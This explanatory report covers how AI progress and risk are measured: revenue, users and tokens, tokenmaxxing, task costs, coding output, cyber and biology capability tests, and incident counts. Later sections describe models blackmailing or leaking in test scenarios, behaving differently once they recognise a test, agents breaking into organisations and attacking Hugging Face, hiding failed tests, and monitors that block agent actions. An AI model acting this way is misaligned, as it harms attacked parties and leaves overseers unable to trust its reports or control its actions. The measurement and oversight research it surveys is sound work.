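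Developers may also report sales through resellers differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer may report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross reporting) or $80 of revenue (net reporting). One developer can therefore report 25% more revenue than another with identical sales.

The most reliable figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, as Clubic reported in May. This means that both roughly tripled during the quarter, since tripling four times gives an 81-fold increase. Also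 in May, Luria put the two companies' combined run rate at more than $70 billion.

Later figures are less certain. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion on 13 August. On 29 September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about that figure.

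If both OpenAI figures were current and used the same definition, its revenue could have grown by as much as 75% in under seven weeks, after growing a little more than threefold in all of 2025. More likely, the August figure was out of date or the definitions differed. Data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, also cast doubt on such rapid growth. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of the two developers' enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Ramp's data cover American businesses, so consumers or foreign customers could have made up the difference. The press figures show that revenue grew a great deal in 2026, but they are not reliable enough to estimate a monthly growth rate.

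### Counting users

An active user is usually an account that did something during a given day, week or month, which might mean sending a prompt or merely opening the app. A person with separate work and home accounts may count twice. The choice of period can change the total severalfold. If 20 people use a chatbot every day and another 80 use it once a month, on scattered days, the service has 100 monthly users, about 39 weekly users and about 23 daily users.

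User counts flatten once most of the likely users have adopted a product, but those users may keep using it more. McKinsey's annual survey shows this among companies. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 89% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, barely up from 88% a year earlier, while the share using it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share that had moved beyond pilots to wider use of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps) rose from 27% to 40%. The US Census question on whether firms use AI has the same limitation, because each firm counts once however much AI it uses.

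Developers can rank in opposite orders by users and by revenue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 analysis that found use of Anthropic's Claude had risen by more than 40% but remained far below ChatGPT's. But press reports that summer put Anthropic's revenue above OpenAI's. If these reports are right, Anthropic was earning much more per user, which is plausible for a company with many business customers.

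### Why tokens can outgrow work

Token counts distinguish a person who asks one question from a person who leaves ten agents running overnight, but they also rise for reasons that have little to do with the amount of work done.

*The Harness Effect* (2026) explains the main reason. An agent works in turns, and at every turn its software sends the model the whole transcript so far. If each turn adds *m* tokens, then over *k* turns the model reads

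$$m + 2m + \dots + km = \frac{m\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads the whole conversation every turn, ten turns take 55,000 input tokens and twenty turns take 210,000. Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the count, even if the agent spends the extra turns correcting its own mistakes. Agents in commercial use read about 100 tokens for every one they write.

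Most of this reading is cheap, because providers store (cache) text that the model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens and costs of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The ranges span low to maximum reasoning effort.

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 3–7% | 90–94% | 2.5–4% |
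| Share of cost | 12–20% | 27–38% | 50–54% |

A chart of total tokens for such agents is therefore mostly a chart of models rereading old text.

### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, several technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and employees responded by using as many as they could. This became known as tokenmaxxing. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use reached 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee, according to a report by The Information cited in Gergely Orosz's newsletter *The Pulse*.

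Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues were running an agent that used huge numbers of tokens and produced little, and that people at the top of the board were doing throwaway work. They also blamed some outages on careless AI-written code. Meta took the board down in early April, within 48 hours of the figures becoming public, according to Computing's *Tokenmaxxing*.

Roytburg recounts a Financial Times report of 12 May that described similar behaviour at Amazon, where employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Roytburg does not mention Amazon withdrawing the leaderboard.

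Orosz also learned how people inflated their AI use elsewhere. A Microsoft engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes to throw away, and gave it tasks that would have been faster to do by hand. Salesforce showed staff a minimum expected spend, and many looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. At Disney, according to Computing, one user sent Claude about 460,000 prompts in nine working days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is nearly two prompts a second, a rate only automated agents could reach.

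The leaderboards had some defenders. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for the software research group DORA, Conaway (2026) grants that a leaderboard can get reluctant developers to try the tools and can reveal skilled users whom others could learn from. But Conaway thinks the drawbacks outweigh these benefits, and prefers measures such as the cost of each accepted code change. Shopify kept its token figures but renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the highest spenders what they are building. This works better because Shopify uses the token count only to decide whose work to ask about.

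How much tokenmaxxing distorted AI companies' revenue depends on the price of the tokens. Orosz estimates that Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or about $15 per million. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million in March, according to Ramp's data, and at that price Meta's tokens would have cost about $69 million. Allowing for a discount, Orosz guesses that they cost at least $100 million. At $100 million a month, Meta's use would amount to less than 2% of the two developers' combined run rate in May, so waste at one company would barely affect it, although the token count had stopped being a useful measure of work inside Meta.

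### The price of a finished task

Falling token prices further weaken the link between tokens and money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, called this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be combined to calculate the growth in token use.

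An average price can also fall without any price cuts if use shifts to cheaper models. The average in Ramp's data fell 41% from March, to 68 cents per million tokens in its September figures. Between early August and September, the share of use going to the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45%. If those models cost $1.20 per million tokens and the others cost 10 cents, that shift alone would lower the average by about 13%.

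Buyers mostly care about the cost of finished work. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) defines this as

$$\text{cost per completed task} = (T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) \times \text{expected attempts}$$

where *T* is the number of input or output tokens and *p* is the price of each. If a cheap model costs 50 cents an attempt and succeeds one time in five, a finished task costs $2.50 on average. A model that costs $2 an attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs $2.22, and leaves fewer failures for someone to find. The cost of an attempt varies enormously. In tests of agents that analyse data, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) calculates $8.46 a task for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents for a GLM model at October 2026 list prices. Having several agents share the work multiplied costs by between 1.7 and 4.

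*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how token prices change over time. Statistical agencies often track the price of the same product, and by that method token prices fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. But developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release better ones at similar prices. Zhu therefore used a regression to compare prices at equal capability, and found a fall of about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), all of it in 2025. The estimate ranged from 29% to 59% when Zhu varied the benchmark-based scale of capability and the treatment of its errors.

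For completed tasks, even the direction of the trend is unclear, because it changed sign when Zhu fitted the regression to a longer moving window of months.

| Months in each regression | Estimated change in price per task, per year |
|---|---|
| 7 | up 120% |
| 13 | down 38% |
| All months together | up 36% |

All three intervals are consistent with no change. Zhu concluded in the paper's first version that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, but later withdrew that conclusion. The figures for tokens per task date from July and August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months too, so the series can't show whether a given model's token use changed.

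The average bill per task can rise even if AI is not getting more expensive for the same work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that bills have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that a model costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and that this share has not increased. Doubling the cost to account for failed attempts would raise the share to about 6%, excluding the cost of checking which attempts failed.

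### From code to earnings

Software development offers the best evidence on how much activity turns into results, because it leaves a record at every stage. The figures on lines of code and releases that Lopopolo cited come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

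| Stage | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. With equal weights, assumed here for simplicity, output at a stage would be

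$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *A* is the AI-assisted output from the stage before and *H* is human effort. Starting from 1 for both, doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises *Y* by 26%, and no further increase in *A* can add even one more percentage point.

The effect shrank further once software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The data don't show whether this is because many of the new apps were poor or because people had not found them yet. The study also omits software that companies build for themselves. This omission could be large, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because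 they could build it with coding agents.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives another example of the gap between activity and output. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American programmers, but that this raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Output barely changed at the announcement. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, kept rising with experience, and had nearly doubled by the tenth month.

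The added pull requests were larger than before, and developers did not have to undo or fix more of them afterwards, so the increase was not simply gaming. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, software took over much of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The target metric recorded the extra output but not the weaker human review. This company was keen on AI and put no limit on token spending, so other companies may gain less. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, which makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

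Effects on company earnings come later still. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had reported 39% in the previous survey. With 1,719 respondents, sampling error could account for the two-point difference. The total effect on earnings could still have grown, because a company whose gain rose from 1% to 4% of earnings would count as a "yes" both times. But the share whose organisations attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6%, which makes a large rise less likely. All these answers are respondents' own judgments.

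### Which questions each measure can answer

Booked revenue is the best of these measures for judging whether developers can pay for their next data centre, provided the accounting method is known. A run rate can show a change in demand sooner, but an unusual month can distort it. Neither can show that models have improved unless prices and distribution stayed about the same.

User counts are better for measuring reach, such as how many people a faulty update might affect. Token volume helps estimate how many chips and how much power are needed, since a data centre has to process wasted tokens too. It is a poor measure of productivity. Software releases, use of the released software, and earnings are more informative, but these data arrive late, and a poor result may reflect slow reorganisation rather than weak AI.

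Safety researchers need data on revenue, users and tokens to interpret accident counts, though none of these quantities measures danger. If accidents double while use triples, total harm may have grown even though the accident rate per use has fallen by a third.

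## Measuring safety-relevant change: dangerous capabilities, behaviour and incidents

Incident counts record harm that has already happened, so anyone who wants a warning also has to examine the AI systems themselves. A system's dangerous capabilities (the harm it could do if misused), behaviour (what it tends to do) and incident record (the harm it has done) are separate facts.

### Attacks on simulated networks

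Breaking into computers is the best-measured dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In AISI's April 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model did so in 6 of 10. The later version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs.

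Ten runs are too few to show that the later version was better. If both versions had the same chance of success, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 37% of the time. The change from no completions to some is much clearer. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collected results for a series of models, including these:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
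|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Between the two Opus models, the average number of steps rose from 11 to 16 while completions stayed at zero, so the average was the earlier warning sign. (AISI reports three completions for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues report two, a figure they took from OpenAI's report on the model.) The runs had a budget of 100 million tokens, or 10 million for GPT-4o. Performance was still improving at the higher limit, so a zero means only that a model failed within its budget.

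AISI also calculates a time horizon for cyberattack skills, at an 80% success rate, from a separate set of shorter, self-contained tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

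AISI can no longer answer that question with its task set. Only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker could do with more tokens. The February estimate was fairly stable, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. The task lengths are less certain, because experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

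The ranges have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on whether a new capability changes the existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. Tests on an undefended range can't measure that balance. AISI is now adding active defences to its tests.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy. If so, a general capability index would give some warning of growing cyber risk, though it would not show when a model can complete a particular attack.

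### Good biology scores and laboratory work

In biology, AI models' high test scores have not so far led to a measured advantage in the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. The whole series was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

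If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. This is strong evidence that AI did not enable most novices to succeed, but the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

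Anterola and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between scores and results. They treat a biological attack as a chain of stages, each of which has to succeed:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

If a model raises the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100%, the overall chance of success only doubles. If a later stage needs hands-on skill and succeeds 2% of the time, the overall chance still cannot exceed 2%. Question-and-answer tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is weakening the practical barriers, and that a single estimate overstates the difficulty of a stage that can be completed in several ways.

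Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people have also had mixed results. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. But Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so neither the rise nor the fall is firmly established.

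### From test scores to expected harm

A regulator would like to know how much harm a score of 6 out of 10 implies. Anterola and colleagues estimate it for each type of attack as

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview with unrestricted public access, their calculation for ransomware attacks on large companies uses these values:

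| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts because of AI | 5,000 a year | Assumed: 10% on top of an assumed 50,000 |
| Probability of success | 60% | AISI's range, 6 of 10 runs |
| Harm per success | $4 million | Assumed |

The product is $12 billion a year. Adding ten types of attack gives $67.9 billion.

The 60% is the only input that comes from testing the model, and it affects just two of the ten types. If the model had never completed the range, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, payment scams and other common attacks, whose inputs are all assumptions. But each additional success in ten runs adds $3 billion a year, which is a large change to base on one run, given that AISI and OpenAI's report differ by one run on GPT-5.5.

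Even the 60% is a doubtful estimate for real attacks. Anterola and colleagues estimate the same probability a second way, by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and get 8.4%. They note this sevenfold difference but do not resolve it. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion. They also chose the baseline inputs so that worldwide cybercrime without AI would cost $500 billion a year, the central value of an estimate with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation leaves out any benefit from defenders' use of AI, which would reduce the total to $30.7 billion if it prevented three-quarters of the harm from common attacks.

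Access affects the estimate more than any of these choices. Limiting the model to vetted customers reduces it to $0.3 billion, but only because Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting would exclude nearly all attackers. They describe their figures as illustrations and say nobody should use them to make release decisions. Their firmest conclusion is that unrestricted public access would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year, which holds even with the lowest baseline. With that baseline, however, it would fail if AI prompted less than about a fourteenth as many extra attempts as they assume, and nobody has measured how many it prompts. The calculation still helps show what to measure next, such as how many attackers get past vetting.

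Under their proposal, a model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed the range at a fixed token budget and the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. The trigger doesn't use the dollar figures. The confidence interval condition is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but even one success puts the lower end above zero. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would work better, since a model would then need at least three completions in ten runs.

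A common trigger would also remove an inconsistency between companies. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" risk category for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range more often but crossed no formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy doesn't have one. An earlier version of the policy left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the cyber category.

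Anterola and colleagues give no total for biology. Too few attacks are on record to check any of the three inputs, so a total would rest entirely on expert judgment.

### How often a model misbehaves

Behavioural tests put a model in situations where it has a choice, and usually measure the share of runs in which it takes an unwanted action. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 100 decisions each in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more knowledge, as measured by MMLU and a test of graduate-level science, tended to avoid these actions less often. The rank correlation between knowledge and avoidance was −0.44 across 21 models, where −1 means exactly opposite orders and 1 means the same order. The more knowledgeable models also tended to be better at ordinary customer-service tasks,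 with a correlation of 0.60. So a developer could make a model a better product while the model's behaviour in such scenarios got worse, though 21 models are a small sample.

The rate from such a test can be much higher than the rate in everyday use, because evaluators choose situations likely to elicit the behaviour. A model that leaks documents in 20% of these scenarios may do so in hardly any real conversations. Comparing two models on the same scenarios is more informative than either rate alone.

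Rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so after 100 clean runs it could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs. Even at 0.01%, a system that handles a million requests a day would misbehave about 100 times a day.

All this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate *b* when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does, and that it recognises a share *a* of tests. The evaluators then observe

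$$\text{observed rate} = b\,(1 - a)$$

With *b* at 4%, a rise in recognition from 20% to 70% lowers the observed rate from 3.2% to 1.2%. The model seems to misbehave less than half as often, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Recognition can also distort capability tests, and Anterola and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's weaker result in biology. Because newer models may be better at recognising tests, falling rates of misbehaviour are weaker evidence of progress than they used to be. Evaluators can compare test results with records of real use and report any signs that the model suspected a test, though a model may suspect one without showing it.

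Statistical checks can help detect when models change their behaviour during evaluation. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told models that they were being evaluated and should act with great caution. They then looked for unlikely patterns of answers and for shifts from the models' earlier results. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of the runs with this instruction. The experiment did not include models trained to avoid detection.

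### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. The researchers combined the results of 26 chat models on a range of general benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models, and then correlated each safety benchmark with that score. The correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests of alignment with human preferences, were 0.79 and 0.62. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two tests were hardly more distinct from general capability than a mathematics test would be. The two tests' correlations with training compute were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.62.

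A developer could therefore train a larger model, watch its "safety" score rise and present the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. The property being tested can still matter. A model that makes fewer medical errors is safer in that respect, even if the reason is that it knows more medicine. But a benchmark that ranks models in the same order as a capability test adds little information beyond that test. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a good safety benchmark either, since random scores would also have one.

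Later work found that safety benchmarks also often disagree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so readers could mistake better reasoning for reduced bias.

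Scoring rules cause some of these problems. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how many "unsafe" verdicts are right) with recall (how many unsafe records the model finds). Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

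$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

This beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which can actually tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks and rates them as safer the less of each task they complete. An agent that tries and fails can therefore score the same as one that refuses. Of the 18 models tested, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score, but it is a small model and may have been unable to finish many of the tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of the 18.

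Small samples can also produce spurious patterns. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw a clear trade-off between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked whether a single safety score makes sense. They analysed results from eight safety benchmarks for the 134 models with complete data. One underlying quantity explained 47% of the variation between models. Three together explained 77% of it: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering harmless requests that look suspicious, with correlations around −0.7. Most of the eight benchmarks reward refusal, so a model that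 refuses more of everything can raise its average while becoming less useful. They did not compare the three quantities with general capability, so it is unclear whether any of them would count as safetywashing.

Dangerous capabilities can be hard to separate from general competence. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a large experiment in which bigger models were more persuasive, mostly because they were better at basics such as staying on topic.

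The labels on safety scores are not standardised either. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, argues that they often use the same name for metrics calculated differently, though it doesn't count the cases. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop such benchmarks. Those in industry said that companies use safety evaluations to make important decisions, but that these evaluations do not include published benchmarks. Public scores may therefore reveal little about why a company decided a model was safe to release.

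### Counting incidents

Incidents are real events, so using them as an indicator doesn't depend on whether a test resembles reality, but outsiders learn of them only when someone makes them public. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches dated back to April, so an outsider's count at the end of June would have missed any that had already happened.

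OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had disclosed other incidents from the summer in which its agents probed US government websites.

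Anyone who counts such events has to decide what one incident is. The Hugging Face attack could count as one attack or as misbehaviour by 700 agents, and Anthropic's announcement as one disclosure or three breaches.

Delays in disclosure make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose that four incidents happen every month. One becomes public in the same month, a second three months later and the other two after six months. At the end of December, a chart of incidents by the month they happened will show four for June, two for September and one for December, an apparent fall of three-quarters even though the actual rate was constant.

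Arranging the chart by disclosure date removes the false decline but puts Anthropic's April breaches in July. Another option is to count only incidents disclosed within a fixed time of occurring, such as 90 days. This treats recent and older months equally but omits incidents that took longer to disclose. It would leave out all the April breaches, since even April 30 was 91 days before Anthropic's announcement.

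Many incidents may never come to light. A simple model of the count is

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{use} \times \text{incidents per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

If ten incidents happen every year and each has a 20% chance of being reported, the expected number of reports is two. If that chance rises to 60%, the expected number triples to six, even though AI is no more dangerous than before. Counts this small also vary by chance. At the 20% rate, none of the ten incidents would be reported in about one year in nine.

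Cybercrime gives a sense of how low the reported share can be. People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, about 3% of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as their estimate of worldwide harm. The true share is probably higher, because the FBI figure covers complaints to one American agency and the worldwide estimate also includes spending on cyber defence.

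The two best-known public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the news. Editors of the AI Incident Database review submitted reports and group those about the same event. The OECD's incident monitor searches news articles automatically. If journalists become more interested in AI, both counts will rise.

Two lists can also be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one list has 30 incidents, the other has 20, and 12 appear on both. The first list then contains 60% of the incidents on the second. If the lists are independent, the first should also contain about 60% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 50. Together the lists contain 38, so about 12 are missing. But lists that depend on the same newspapers are not independent. They tend to include the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones, so this method will usually underestimate the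 total.

New laws should make reporting more complete. California's frontier AI law requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Anterola and colleagues hope that reports under the Californian and European laws will eventually replace some of the assumptions in their harm estimates.

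These laws cover only incidents that meet their definitions, and reports to a government don't automatically reach the public. The laws will also raise the share of incidents that developers report, so official counts could jump in 2027 even if the number of incidents stays the same. Regulators could make the jump easier to interpret by also asking developers to report older incidents, with the dates each one happened, was discovered and became public.

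## Measuring how far AI automates AI research

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and much of this work goes into building the next models. This could speed up progress, since better models may help researchers produce still better ones. At the extreme, a system would design and build its successor without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have such a system.

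The main safety concern is that research could move too fast for people to check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a team's agents make 100 code changes a day and people review all of them. If a year later the agents make 400 changes a day and people review 150, the reviewers are doing more work than before, but 250 changes a day go unchecked.

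Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller records of their work than people do and can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for measuring how far AI automates AI research. Most need data that only AI companies have, though governments could collect some of these metrics confidentially and publish industry totals.

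The simplest indicator to calculate is the share of research spending that goes to computing. It should rise as machines take over work from people, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for a large training run. If a company spends $6 billion of its $8 billion research budget on computing and then buys another $4 billion of chips, the share rises from 75% to 83% without any automation.

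A breakdown of computing by purpose is more informative than the total, especially if it separates what a company's own agents use from what serves customers. Outsiders can roughly estimate this breakdown from spending, but the result depends on the categories they use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so an observer who saw only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction.

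Outsiders can also count a company's researchers from public profiles. A falling headcount would suggest automation, but companies may keep hiring until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while they do the remaining work that machines can't.

A company could learn how its researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to directing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may object to it. Surveys are cheaper and can compare safety teams with others, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its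 sample size and how its questions were framed.

Anyone with access to a model can test it on research tasks, such as reproducing a published result. These tests can give early warning, though most cover software engineering rather than choosing what to study. A more expensive experiment compares people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks. If mixed teams do best, people still add something, but they may be doing a different part of the job rather than supervising the AI.

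To measure oversight, a company can tell a model to sabotage an experiment and count how often its safeguards detect the sabotage. This tests the safeguards but doesn't show whether a model would try sabotage unprompted. Companies can also take a random sample of AI-written work and record who reviewed it, what defects it had and when they were found. More recorded defects could mean worse work or better checking. Listing the actions that AI may take without approval is easier, but staff may approve the requests that need approval without properly checking them.

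Chan and colleagues would also count incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert real research, for example by hiding a failed test. Companies would have to distinguish sabotage from misunderstanding, and the count would not include attempts that a system hid well.

The closest published figures come from the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one system checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A blocked action is not necessarily an attempt at subversion, and the block rate could fall because the agents behave better or because the monitor misses more.

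Most of these metrics lag behind automation, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They are more useful together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

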